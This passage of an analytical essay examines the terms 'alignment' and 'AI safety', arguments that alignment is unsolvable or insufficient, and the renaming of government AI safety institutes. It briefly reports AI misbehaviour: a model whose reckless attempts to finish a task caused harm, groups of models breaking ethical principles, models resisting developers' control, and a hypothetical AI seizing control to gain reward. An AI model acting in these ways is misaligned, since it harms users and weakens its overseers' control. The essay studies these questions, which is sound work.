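The second claim is that alignment isn't solvable even with a fixed target. Großmann cites proofs that checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. For more general systems the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can always give the right answer. Testing can't prove that a system is aligned either, because no finite set of tests covers an unlimited range of inputs. Monitoring can miss harmful behaviour, and training rewards imperfect stand-ins for what people want.

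Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. In one of Großmann's examples, a model that must not attack software writes a secure chat program. It detects a previously unknown flaw in a popular library and avoids it with an odd workaround, and the workaround shows an observant hacker where the flaw is.

The proofs concern the worst case, as Großmann says, and don't rule out success with particular systems. Nobody can prove that an aircraft will survive every conceivable event, but people still fly. Großmann's answer is that very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. If each session has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in n sessions is

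1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If an AI system fails in one session out of a million on average, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent after a million sessions and more than 99.99 percent after ten million. How much this matters depends on what one failure does. For most failures, such as losing a batch of evaluations, a low rate is good enough because a company can recover. But one in a million would be far too high for an act that could kill everyone.

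The third claim, that alignment isn't sufficient, would hold even if the first two were wrong. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who can't break into a target because they don't know its software. An aligned AI explains the software, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each request is acceptable on its own, but together the answers make the attack possible. AI can also overwhelm institutions by making harmless actions easy. Submitting hundreds of comments to a public consultation used to take a lot of work, which limited how many officials had to read.

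Groups of aligned AIs may also behave worse than their members. In an experiment that Großmann cites, researchers built organisations out of models that Anthropic had trained to follow its constitution. The organisations achieved business goals better than single models did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. Großmann concedes that neither this experiment nor similar ones established that the individual models were perfectly aligned. They show that the effects of current training don't reliably carry over to groups, but not that good members can form a bad group, although human organisations make that plausible.

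Großmann concludes that societies should keep monitoring the effects of AI and make their institutions more resilient now rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. This is good advice even for someone who doesn't accept that alignment is "unsolvable", because resilience would also help if a solution took a long time.

### Two ways to rescue the inference

Someone could accept most of these objections and still put alignment first. A very capable AI that really tried to help could advise people on how to prevent coups, defend against engineered viruses and reform their institutions. Solving alignment would then be enough, because it would give people the means to solve everything else.

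This might well be true, but it depends on several further assumptions. The help has to arrive before the disaster. The people who control the AI have to want those problems solved, and a dictator, for example, may not want advice on preventing dictatorship. They also need good reason to trust the AI's advice, which brings back the assurance problem. Some problems come from conflict rather than ignorance, so two countries in an arms race could each have an excellent AI adviser and still be afraid to stop first.

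The other way is to define alignment broadly. In the sense Yudkowsky used in 2015, an aligned AI produces good outcomes by definition, so Nielsen's virus, Barnett's suffering machines and Großmann's hackers would all be failures of alignment. The whole difficulty is then to find out whether an AI is aligned, which no test before release could establish. When a company reports that its model is its best-aligned yet, it is describing how the model behaved in tests. A listener who takes this as a promise of good outcomes is applying Yudkowsky's definition to the company's test results.

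### Does the confusion always reassure?

Krueger ends his essay by listing five confusions about alignment, and says that all of them make the situation seem better than it is. Each could also make it seem worse than it is.

| What people confuse | How it can reassure | How it can alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Being aligned and being known to be aligned | "Aligned" sounds like a proven fact | A lack of proof sounds like proof of misalignment |
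| A degree and a yes or no | "Aligned" hides the remaining faults | One bad action makes the whole model "misaligned" |
| A tool that obeys and an agent that people can trust with power | A good assistant seems fit to run a company | A simple tool seems to need perfect values |
| Today's techniques and those that superintelligence will need | Success now seems to promise success later | Failure now seems to promise failure later |
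| Solving alignment and preventing catastrophe | A technical solution seems to be enough | Without a technical solution, catastrophe seems certain |

Talk of alignment probably gives the public false reassurance more often than false alarm, since the companies that talk most about it want customers to trust their products. But it also causes false alarm, because "misaligned" can suggest a machine with hostile plans of its own. Anthropic is fairly confident that Mythos Preview's worst actions were instead reckless attempts to finish a task that a user had assigned.

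Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who complained of "subtle word games", thinks the field's vocabulary often exaggerates the danger. He objects to terms such as "reward", "optimal" and "agent" because their everyday meanings suggest things that aren't in the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a model. But the everyday word suggests something the model wants, which makes it seem natural that a powerful AI would seize control to get more of it. Krueger's comparison with dog treats has the same effect, because dogs do want treats.

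Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, agreed that such terms can mislead but denied that the case for danger depends on them. Turner had criticised an argument by Ajeya Cotra in which an AI eventually finds that a coup would bring it the most reward. Greenblatt replied that replacing "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" would leave the argument just as strong.

Greenblatt's substitution is a good test of whether an argument depends only on the word. An argument that passes still needs evidence that training would make an AI pursue that thing. Other participants suspected that people judge the terms by what they already believe, so that those who expect disaster find "reward" a helpful metaphor and others find it misleading.

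Turner and Krueger are mostly discussing different words, so both could be right about their own examples. But the last confusion on Krueger's list shows that "alignment" itself can exaggerate the danger. People who treat solving alignment as the only way to prevent catastrophe, and doubt that anyone will solve it in time, may give up hope too early. The best answer to them is Krueger's point from 2023 that governments can also reduce the risk.

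## Should "AI safety" cover present harms as well as catastrophes?

Unlike Soares, who wants to drop the word "safety", Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to keep it and apply it more widely. Their Safety Conception covers research on any kind of harm from AI. They complain that many safety researchers who would probably accept this definition don't follow it in practice.

### The concept people profess and the one they apply

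Philosophers distinguish a group's manifest concept, the one its members believe they are using, from its operative concept, the one that matches how they apply a word in practice. If a university says it promotes lecturers for excellence but always promotes the ones who bring in grants, its manifest concept of merit is excellence and its operative concept is fundraising.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety researchers take themselves to be using the Safety Conception, but that it often doesn't guide their practice. They describe two trends that conflict with it. One is to reserve "AI safety" for catastrophes from future systems. The other is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that research counts only if it uses engineers' methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is. That would exclude philosophical arguments about why an AI might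 seek power and proposals to license very large training runs.

Their evidence for the engineering trend is weak. The main passage they rely on recommends an approach "inspired by" system safety but does not exclude other work.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

To decide between these concepts, Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering, a method in which philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the word. The answer depends on what the concept is for. Feminist philosophers, for example, have looked for concepts of gender that would help end oppression. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and that helps reduce harm from AI.

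They think only harm reduction can explain why a philosopher writing about power-seeking and an engineer detecting odd inputs work in the same field. A narrower concept would also hide connections between problems. A language model produces hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both were in the text it learned from, so it would be strange to treat only one as a safety problem.

They imagine three research communities and compare how well each would reduce harm. The first chooses projects and expert advisers purely by how much they can reduce harm, the second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. They argue that the first would do best because the other two automatically pass over some useful work. They add that defining AI safety as preventing catastrophes encourages gatekeeping. Two teams could run much the same experiment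 on a current model, but only the team that already believes in future catastrophe would think to present it as safety research.

The unrestricted community reduces more harm almost by definition, since its members always pick the work that reduces harm most. Real researchers who adopted the broad concept would still choose topics according to fashion, friends and funding. And if one field passes over some work, another field can do it. The argument therefore depends on what safety researchers actually study, whether they work with people who study other harms, and which problems nobody studies.

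### What safety papers study

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers from nearly 2,800 search results. They left out papers that gave no clear safety motivation or were too specific to one application, and sorted the rest by the risk each addressed. The table lists these risks from most to least common.

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on mislabelled or corrupted data |
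| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system is for |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot breaks a rule while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone doctors an input or poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
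| Undesirable behaviour | An agent tampers with its own reward or resists correction |

The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the bottom row, although misalignment, a closely related subject, is in the middle. The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh shows that many researchers who care about safety study ordinary failures. But it can't settle what "AI safety" should mean, because they had to decide what safety included before they could count papers on it.

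### Two groups of co-authors

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed authors as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all their keywords came from one list, and as mixed otherwise. Then they mapped co-authorships, leaving out authors with only one paper.

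They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. This figure probably leaves out the mixed authors, who made up 51 percent of the 4,564 people on the map, because the rates for pure authors alone reproduce it. Pure safety authors stayed on their own side in 73.5 percent of collaborations and pure ethics authors in 68.2 percent. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, that means about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, or 491 out of 591 (83.1 percent). If pure authors had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51 percent, so the division is real. But it is less complete than 83.1 percent implies, although a single keyword was enough to classify an author as mixed.

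Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the camps depends on a handful of people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the network's general shape, in which a few prolific authors connect everyone. Their better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other through five co-authorships or fewer, compared with 21.5 percent expected by chance.

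None of this shows that the names caused the separation. Researchers who attack language models and those who study discrimination law have different skills, and might never have written papers together whatever their fields were called.

### Who is left out

*Whose Safety?* mainly examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva had the language models classify papers using the narrow definition of safety that prevails in AI companies' policies. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when they first outnumbered ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

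Silva acknowledges that the definitions produce part of this result, because they assign most work on social bias to ethics, leaving little of it in safety papers. Definitions also affect which papers count as safety research. For the 4,317 papers that Silva's study shares with Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!*, Silva's models agreed with 81 percent of the earlier ethics labels but only 27 percent of the safety labels, mostly because Silva put work on robustness and general reliability in other categories.

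One test avoids this problem. Silva also used models to record the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm, whichever field the paper belonged to. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three used the language of safety. Some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures. Researchers had found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models less toxic, work badly for speakers of African American English. A developer who installs such a filter can report progress on safety, while the literature on bias covers the harm to people whose ordinary speech the filter blocks. This is the best example in favour of the Safety Conception, because anyone trying to reduce overall harm would have to count both effects.

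Silva explains the gap using the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he stood for all of humanity. In Silva's view, researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias based on who suffers it, not how severe it is. The counts fit this explanation, but the gap could also exist because researchers on racial harm already had their own conferences. Three of these accounted for 55 percent of the race-focused papers. Work on harm to people was not scarce overall, since Silva found almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the six years. The safety papers also seldom dealt with catastrophe.

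### The engineers' objection

Safety engineers have a different complaint, that AI researchers took the word "safety" without the discipline behind it. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that AI researchers confuse safety with meeting a requirement. A requirement for a self-driving car might be to get into the correct lane before a turn, but a car could do this every time and still endanger other road users. A matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

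Khlaaf treats alignment as a requirement that a system do what people intend, whereas safety concerns the harm it may do even when it works as intended. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had instead concentrated on harm that nobody intended. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the field's vocabulary with real incidents. They found that the vocabulary describes a range of the problems, but that a full account must also include the people and institutions around the machine.

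Dobbe (2025) later developed this point in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first *International AI Safety Report*. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and rules, and never of a model alone. For example, weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is safe because pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Face recognition can be highly accurate and still be dangerous if a government uses it to persecute a minority. A model that could be used for anything has no specific context in which to judge its safety, so Dobbe calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

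Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". Their main example is the "safety case". In older industries, this is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting, and regulators often rely on it when they approve the system. AI companies use the phrase for arguments that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe", without saying how unlikely a catastrophe has to be. Engineers, by contrast, sort safety systems into four standard levels by how often they may fail when needed, from 1 to 10 percent of the time at the lowest level to 0.001 to 0.01 percent at the highest. Soares would call an AGI safe with up to a 50 percent chance of killing a billion people, which wouldn't meet even the lowest level.

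Khlaaf and West worry that officials who see a familiar term will assume a company has met the standard it usually implies. They also object to companies deciding how much risk is tolerable. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, held that in a democracy technologists should estimate the risks and society should decide which to accept.

The objection is strong for terms like "safety case", which have a technical meaning that people rely on. It is weaker for the word "safety", which isn't exclusive to engineering. The numbers are also hard to transfer. Khlaaf's earlier paper explains that hardware parts fail randomly at measurable rates, while software fails because of its design. Nobody knows how to show that a language model will cause a disaster on fewer than 0.01 percent of occasions.

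People who fear extinction have also drawn on the discipline. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) applies a standard formula to existential danger, treating risk as the product of vulnerability, exposure and hazard. Under this scheme, robustness research reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the safety cases that AI developers write, but sketches a better one for two of the dangers that worry them most, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction.

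The engineers agree with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about much of this. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, which is very close to the Safety Conception. The two groups disagree about methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't want to require engineering methods for work to count as AI safety, partly because traditional engineering has never dealt with a machine that pursues its own goals.

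### Harms nobody sees

Deepak P. (2024) argues in *AI Safety* that people ordinarily call something safe if nothing unexpected or undesirable visibly happens. A developer can therefore make an AI look safe by removing its bugs, protecting it from hackers and preventing obvious disasters, while less visible harms continue. A broader definition of "AI safety" might not solve this problem.

Suppose an AI that has neither crashed nor been hacked rejects a job applicant for reasons that closely track her race or sex. She usually has to prove discrimination herself, but the AI gives no reasons, so she has no evidence and may never suspect anything. If the developer made the AI explain its decisions, she might be able to complain, so a developer who wants a reputation for safety is better off keeping the system opaque. Deepak P. wants developers to disclose their code and data, the objectives they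 gave the system, and the reasons for each decision, but finds little demand for such disclosure in the official enthusiasm for AI safety that began in late 2023.

The everyday meaning of "safety" probably doesn't lead people to overlook hidden harms. Drug and food safety regulators look largely for harms that no patient or diner could notice. People who fear AI takeover also worry most about a hidden danger, a model that conceals its intentions. Interpretability, the attempt to see inside models, was the largest topic in Silva's safety papers.

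But those researchers are mostly trying to explain models to other researchers. Only 2 percent of the interpretability papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and safety papers in general rarely used the methods that could uncover the applicant's case.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
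| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Study deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Carry out audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Deepak P. is therefore right about a gap in the research, whether or not the word caused it. Ethics researchers don't fill that gap very well either, since fewer than one in twenty of their papers includes an audit.

### The case for a narrow word

People who think AI might kill everyone have a good reason to resist a broad definition. If "AI safety" covers rude chatbots, biased software and human extinction, a company can hire a large safety team, assign all of it to making chatbots polite, and truthfully say that it is investing in safety. Critch and others introduced the term "existential safety" so that preventing extinction would have a name that doesn't also cover milder problems.

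Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a community that follows the Safety Conception will still put work on extinction first if that work reduces harm the most. Their concept only stops catastrophe from getting priority automatically.

Whether work on catastrophe has more merit than other work depends mostly on how probable extinction is. Suppose a project would cut the risk by a thousandth of its current size. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the project saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the chance is one in a billion, it saves less than a hundredth of a life. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe won't have more merit, but they don't estimate the probability of extinction.

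Their reply also assumes that people can compare the merits fairly. But they themselves point out that research on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Someone who fears extinction should worry about this, because a committee choosing between a measured reduction in bias and a speculative argument about superintelligence will probably fund the work on bias. Making catastrophe a separate field protects research on it from that comparison, but has the drawback of protecting weak research too.

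A new name wouldn't satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, however, because they say their arguments apply to any separate discipline that deals only with existential risk. They want researchers on both kinds of harm to share conferences and funders, and they want AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

### Words and priorities

We can test whether a disagreement is about words by giving each thing its own name and seeing what is left to argue about. When Silva's models and Roytburg and Miller's differ on whether a paper on robust image classifiers is safety research, separate names leave nothing to argue about. The complaint about "safety cases" would mostly go away if companies called their documents something else, though Khlaaf and West would still object to companies choosing the level of acceptable risk.

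Changing the vocabulary would not settle other disagreements. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva thinks that racism has already been catastrophic. Silva and Tegmark disagree about how likely extinction is and how much present suffering should matter compared with that risk.

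The question is hardest when an institution has attached consequences to the word "safety". AI companies' safety frameworks set out which test results will make a company add safeguards or hold back a model. According to Silva, most of them cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for a model that treats racial groups unequally. NVIDIA's is an exception because it sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an ethics committee for review. At most other companies, well-documented discrimination of that kind could still trigger nothing in the safety framework. Calling it a safety problem wouldn't change that by itself, but it would give people inside the company a reason to ask why the framework leaves it out.

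## Why did governments remove "safety" from the names of their institutes?

In late 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test the most advanced models. The United States also founded a consortium of more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines and measurements. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network. By the end of May 2026, all four bodies had dropped the word "safety" from their names.

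| Announced | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 9 December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| 29 May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium | NIST AI Consortium |

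Soares wanted people to abandon the label "AI safety" if it confused them about their goal. No government gave that reason for renaming its institute, but the renamings are probably the closest thing to an experiment on whether changing an institute's name changes its work.

### What the governments said

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the first change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said its work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. But in the same announcement, the government created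 a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, so the work changed at least a little.

The American explanation was more combative. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that these would no longer limit innovators. He said that people had imposed them "under the guise of national security", rather than safety, yet he kept national security as the standard that AI systems would have to meet.

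The network's members gave a blander reason for its new name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep up with AI. "Measurement" and "evaluation" describe what the members do, but not what they are worried about. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI and runs the consortium, said the consortium's new name reflected wider goals, including innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI.

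### Accidents and adversaries

Only Britain replaced "safety" with "security", and engineers use those words for different things. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define safety as avoiding unintended harm, and security as withstanding deliberate attacks on an AI system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line might corrupt it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. This protects against accidents such as noise, but not against an attacker, Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice has to use a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob have.

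Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting AI from attackers. The British government uses it differently, as Kyle mainly wanted to protect the country from people who use AI. Which risks "safety" and "security" cover therefore depends on which sense the speaker means.

| What happens | Safety (Lin and colleagues) | Security (Lin and colleagues) | Security (British government) |
|---|---|---|---|
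| Hiring software discriminates, though nobody intended it | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| A criminal steals a company's model | Left out | Covered | Covered if the threat is serious |
| A terrorist gets help with a virus from a model that has no safeguards | Left out | Left out | Covered |
| A model resists its developers' control | Covered | Left out | Covered, according to Kyle |

The terrorist fits neither engineering definition because he intends the harm but doesn't attack the AI. If he had to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, Lin and colleagues would call that a security failure. The international reports' broad definition of safety covers his case because it includes malicious use. Lin and colleagues consider that definition useful for general discussion but too vague for choosing defences.

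The word "security" is hardest to apply to a model that resists control, because no human adversary is involved. An institute can include this case by treating the model itself as a possible adversary. Kyle (2025) did roughly this ten days after the renaming, in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees his department. Citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and said that Britain couldn't ignore these risks. The original announcement hadn't mentioned risks from the models themselves.

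Attacks can also cause accidents, and safety flaws can enable attacks. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it crashes, a security breach has caused a safety failure. A predictable bias is a safety flaw that a propagandist could exploit. Investigators may not know at first which kind of failure occurred. When a reported telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States on 13 November 2026, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible, and he said he couldn't rule anything out (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). An agency responsible only for attacks, or only for accidents, wouldn't have known whether the case was its responsibility.

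### Britain after the change

The clearest loss in Britain was the institute's work on bias. In his letter, Kyle assigned that work to other parts of his department, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination. He didn't say how much bias research the institute was giving up. If it had done very little, the new name mainly made an existing limit official. For people harmed by biased systems, it would matter more whether the other programmes had enough money and expertise than which office ran them.

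The institute kept working on loss of control, even though "security" can suggest only defence against hackers and terrorists. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making advanced AI systems act as people intend.

The institute's funding grew too. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million (about $161 million), and another £100 million for a national AI biosecurity laboratory. The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which are a more likely reason for the money than the name change 20 months earlier. But the new name didn't mean Britain was giving up on the institute.

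### The United States after the change

CAISI kept much of its predecessor's job. Under President Biden, leading companies had agreed to share details of their models voluntarily, and the Commerce Department told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and test for dangerous capabilities. The new remit focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That wording makes it harder to justify work on dangers nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a superintelligence escaping human control.

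Other parts of the remit were more nationalistic. CAISI had to compare American and foreign AI, resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by other governments, and help the United States dominate international standards. It also had to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI. The remit included finding vulnerabilities in American systems but didn't mention covert behaviour in them, although a misaligned American model could also behave covertly.

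ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that by November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the job within days of getting it in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Britain's extra £120 million is about 16 times the US centre's annual funding, though the government may spend it over several years.

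The renaming doesn't easily explain this decline, because CAISI got its name in June 2025 and Congress didn't start asking why the reports had suddenly stopped until August 2026. The loss of two directors and the centre's relationship with the White House are more direct explanations. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that the centre might gain influence and money.

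The US government was still interested in testing AI models after it removed "safety" from its institute's name. In June 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which rejects burdensome regulation but says that advanced AI raises new national security questions. According to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), it encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to new models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had said 90 days. A safety institute would want this kind of early access, and the administration was willing to ask for it in the name of security. The same month, a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)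 reports.

The consortium shows a similar mixture. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says that much of its earlier work will continue, and NIST restarted its group on chemical and biological security. Another NIST group has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its listed topics are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Its purpose is to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

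NIST also restricts what members can say about the consortium. They must keep to a set description, which refers to "innovative and secure development and use of AI". Members can repost NIST's own announcements but must submit opinion articles to NIST for clearance. A member who considers the work AI safety therefore can't publicly describe the consortium that way without permission.

### Institutes that kept the word

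Singapore and Canada, which belong to the same network as Britain and the United States, still have AI safety institutes. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the network's first guide for outside evaluators and several papers by its members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of models alone, and Canada's wrote about how much evaluators should disclose. France's institute, whose name refers to evaluation and security, wrote about setting priorities when resources are short.

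Nobody could reliably tell from these subjects which institutes had "safety" in their names. This is weak evidence, since the members chose topics for a joint project, and institutes may differ more in their other work. Britain and the United States are a stronger comparison. Both dropped "safety" within four months of each other, but then one institute gained money and kept publishing while the other lost its leaders and went quiet, so removing the word can't by itself explain the difference.

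A name could still affect less visible things, such as who applies for a job, which ministers defend the budget, or whether a researcher proposes a study of discrimination. Nobody has compared applications or rejected proposals from before and after the changes. The renamings also coincided with new political priorities, so even a large change in the research wouldn't show that the name had caused it.

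### A signal, a narrowing or a retreat?

The renamings may have been mostly political signals. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By then, some opponents of the word "safety" associated it with governments and companies deciding what chatbots could say, and with rules that slow down developers. Lutnick's complaint about censorship and Kyle's assurance about freedom of speech both fit this reading. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the consortium's renaming as part of a continuing shift under Trump.

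Kyle presented the British change as a narrowing, and wrote that the new name was closer to what the public expected of such an institute. A small organisation has to choose its subjects, and people who think "AI safety" covers too much may welcome a narrower name. It won't satisfy all of them, because someone worried about extinction could reasonably ask why the institute covers fraud when loss of control appears only at the end of a letter.

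In a statement for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, Khlaaf (2025) welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the military use of AI. But she warned that "under the banner of security" it might check AI systems only superficially and approve them before they were ready. She wanted evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships. The government had announced a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release as the institute's new name.

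The American change is best explained as a signal, since Lutnick said openly that he was rejecting the previous approach. The British change was probably both a signal and a real narrowing of focus. "Retreat" fits the American centre's later silence, but it hardly fits the British institute, which got more money and began funding alignment research. Khlaaf's warning is about the quality and independence of the testing, which a bigger budget doesn't guarantee.

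### OpenAI and "safely"

OpenAI also removed a reference to safety from its mission. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the company used to say it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), a tax return filed by American non-profits, the mission is only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

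The report is therefore true, but OpenAI's 2018 charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words as the new sentence, without "safely", and dealt with safety in a separate commitment. The company also still uses the word, as Wilfley and colleagues' counts from its website show.

Fortune (2026) connects the edit with OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company and reports concern that it will put less emphasis on safety. A company can care about safety without mentioning it in a one-sentence mission, so the other deletion, of the promise that OpenAI had no need to make money for investors, is better evidence for that concern. OpenAI could hardly keep making that promise after the restructuring.

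### "Safety" in 2026

The word "safety" is still common outside the institutes' names. Bengio and colleagues kept it in the title of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Like the Paris Call, the title of an October speech by Britain's AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), pairs safety with security and so covers both accidents and attacks.

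Neither government has restored "safety" to its institute's name. The AI Security Institute (2026) still used its new name when it wrote to the British prime minister on 29 November. The American centre has changed its name again. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

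Trump said in early December that the new term was "much more accurate". An American official who refers to the risks of super intelligence could now mean either machines far beyond human abilities or an ordinary chatbot. When a reporter asked Mullin about AI during the flight stoppage, he corrected the reporter, saying, "We call it 'SI' around here". But Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" more than two months after the order.

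## Which label should be preferred?

A government can rename an institute by announcing it, but nobody can rename a research field that way. Anyone who wants a better label has to persuade a lot of other people to use it. The arguments for the various candidates mostly appeal to five tests. A good label

- names the real goal,
- excludes easy substitutes for that goal,
- keeps its meaning as more people use it,
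- makes sense to outsiders, and
- doesn't presuppose a particular solution.

These tests conflict. If outsiders understand and respect a label, companies and grant applicants have a reason to stretch it to cover what they already do. An ugly technical term is less likely to be stretched because few people want to use it. Naming the real goal can also let people apply the label to other work. Christiano made this complaint about defining alignment by good outcomes, since nearly everyone thinks their work will have good outcomes. A narrow description of the danger excludes such work, but it may also leave out other dangers that matter just as much.

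Which label is best also depends on what it is for. Most people who propose new labels want a name for the effort to stop AI from destroying humanity or its future, so it is fairest to judge the labels by how well they name that effort. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want one field to cover every kind of harm, so they have much less reason to replace "AI safety".

### "AI safety" and "AGI safety"

"AI safety" is easy to understand. A lecturer who covers the subject in an undergraduate economics course much prefers it to "alignment", because students new to the issues find it far clearer.

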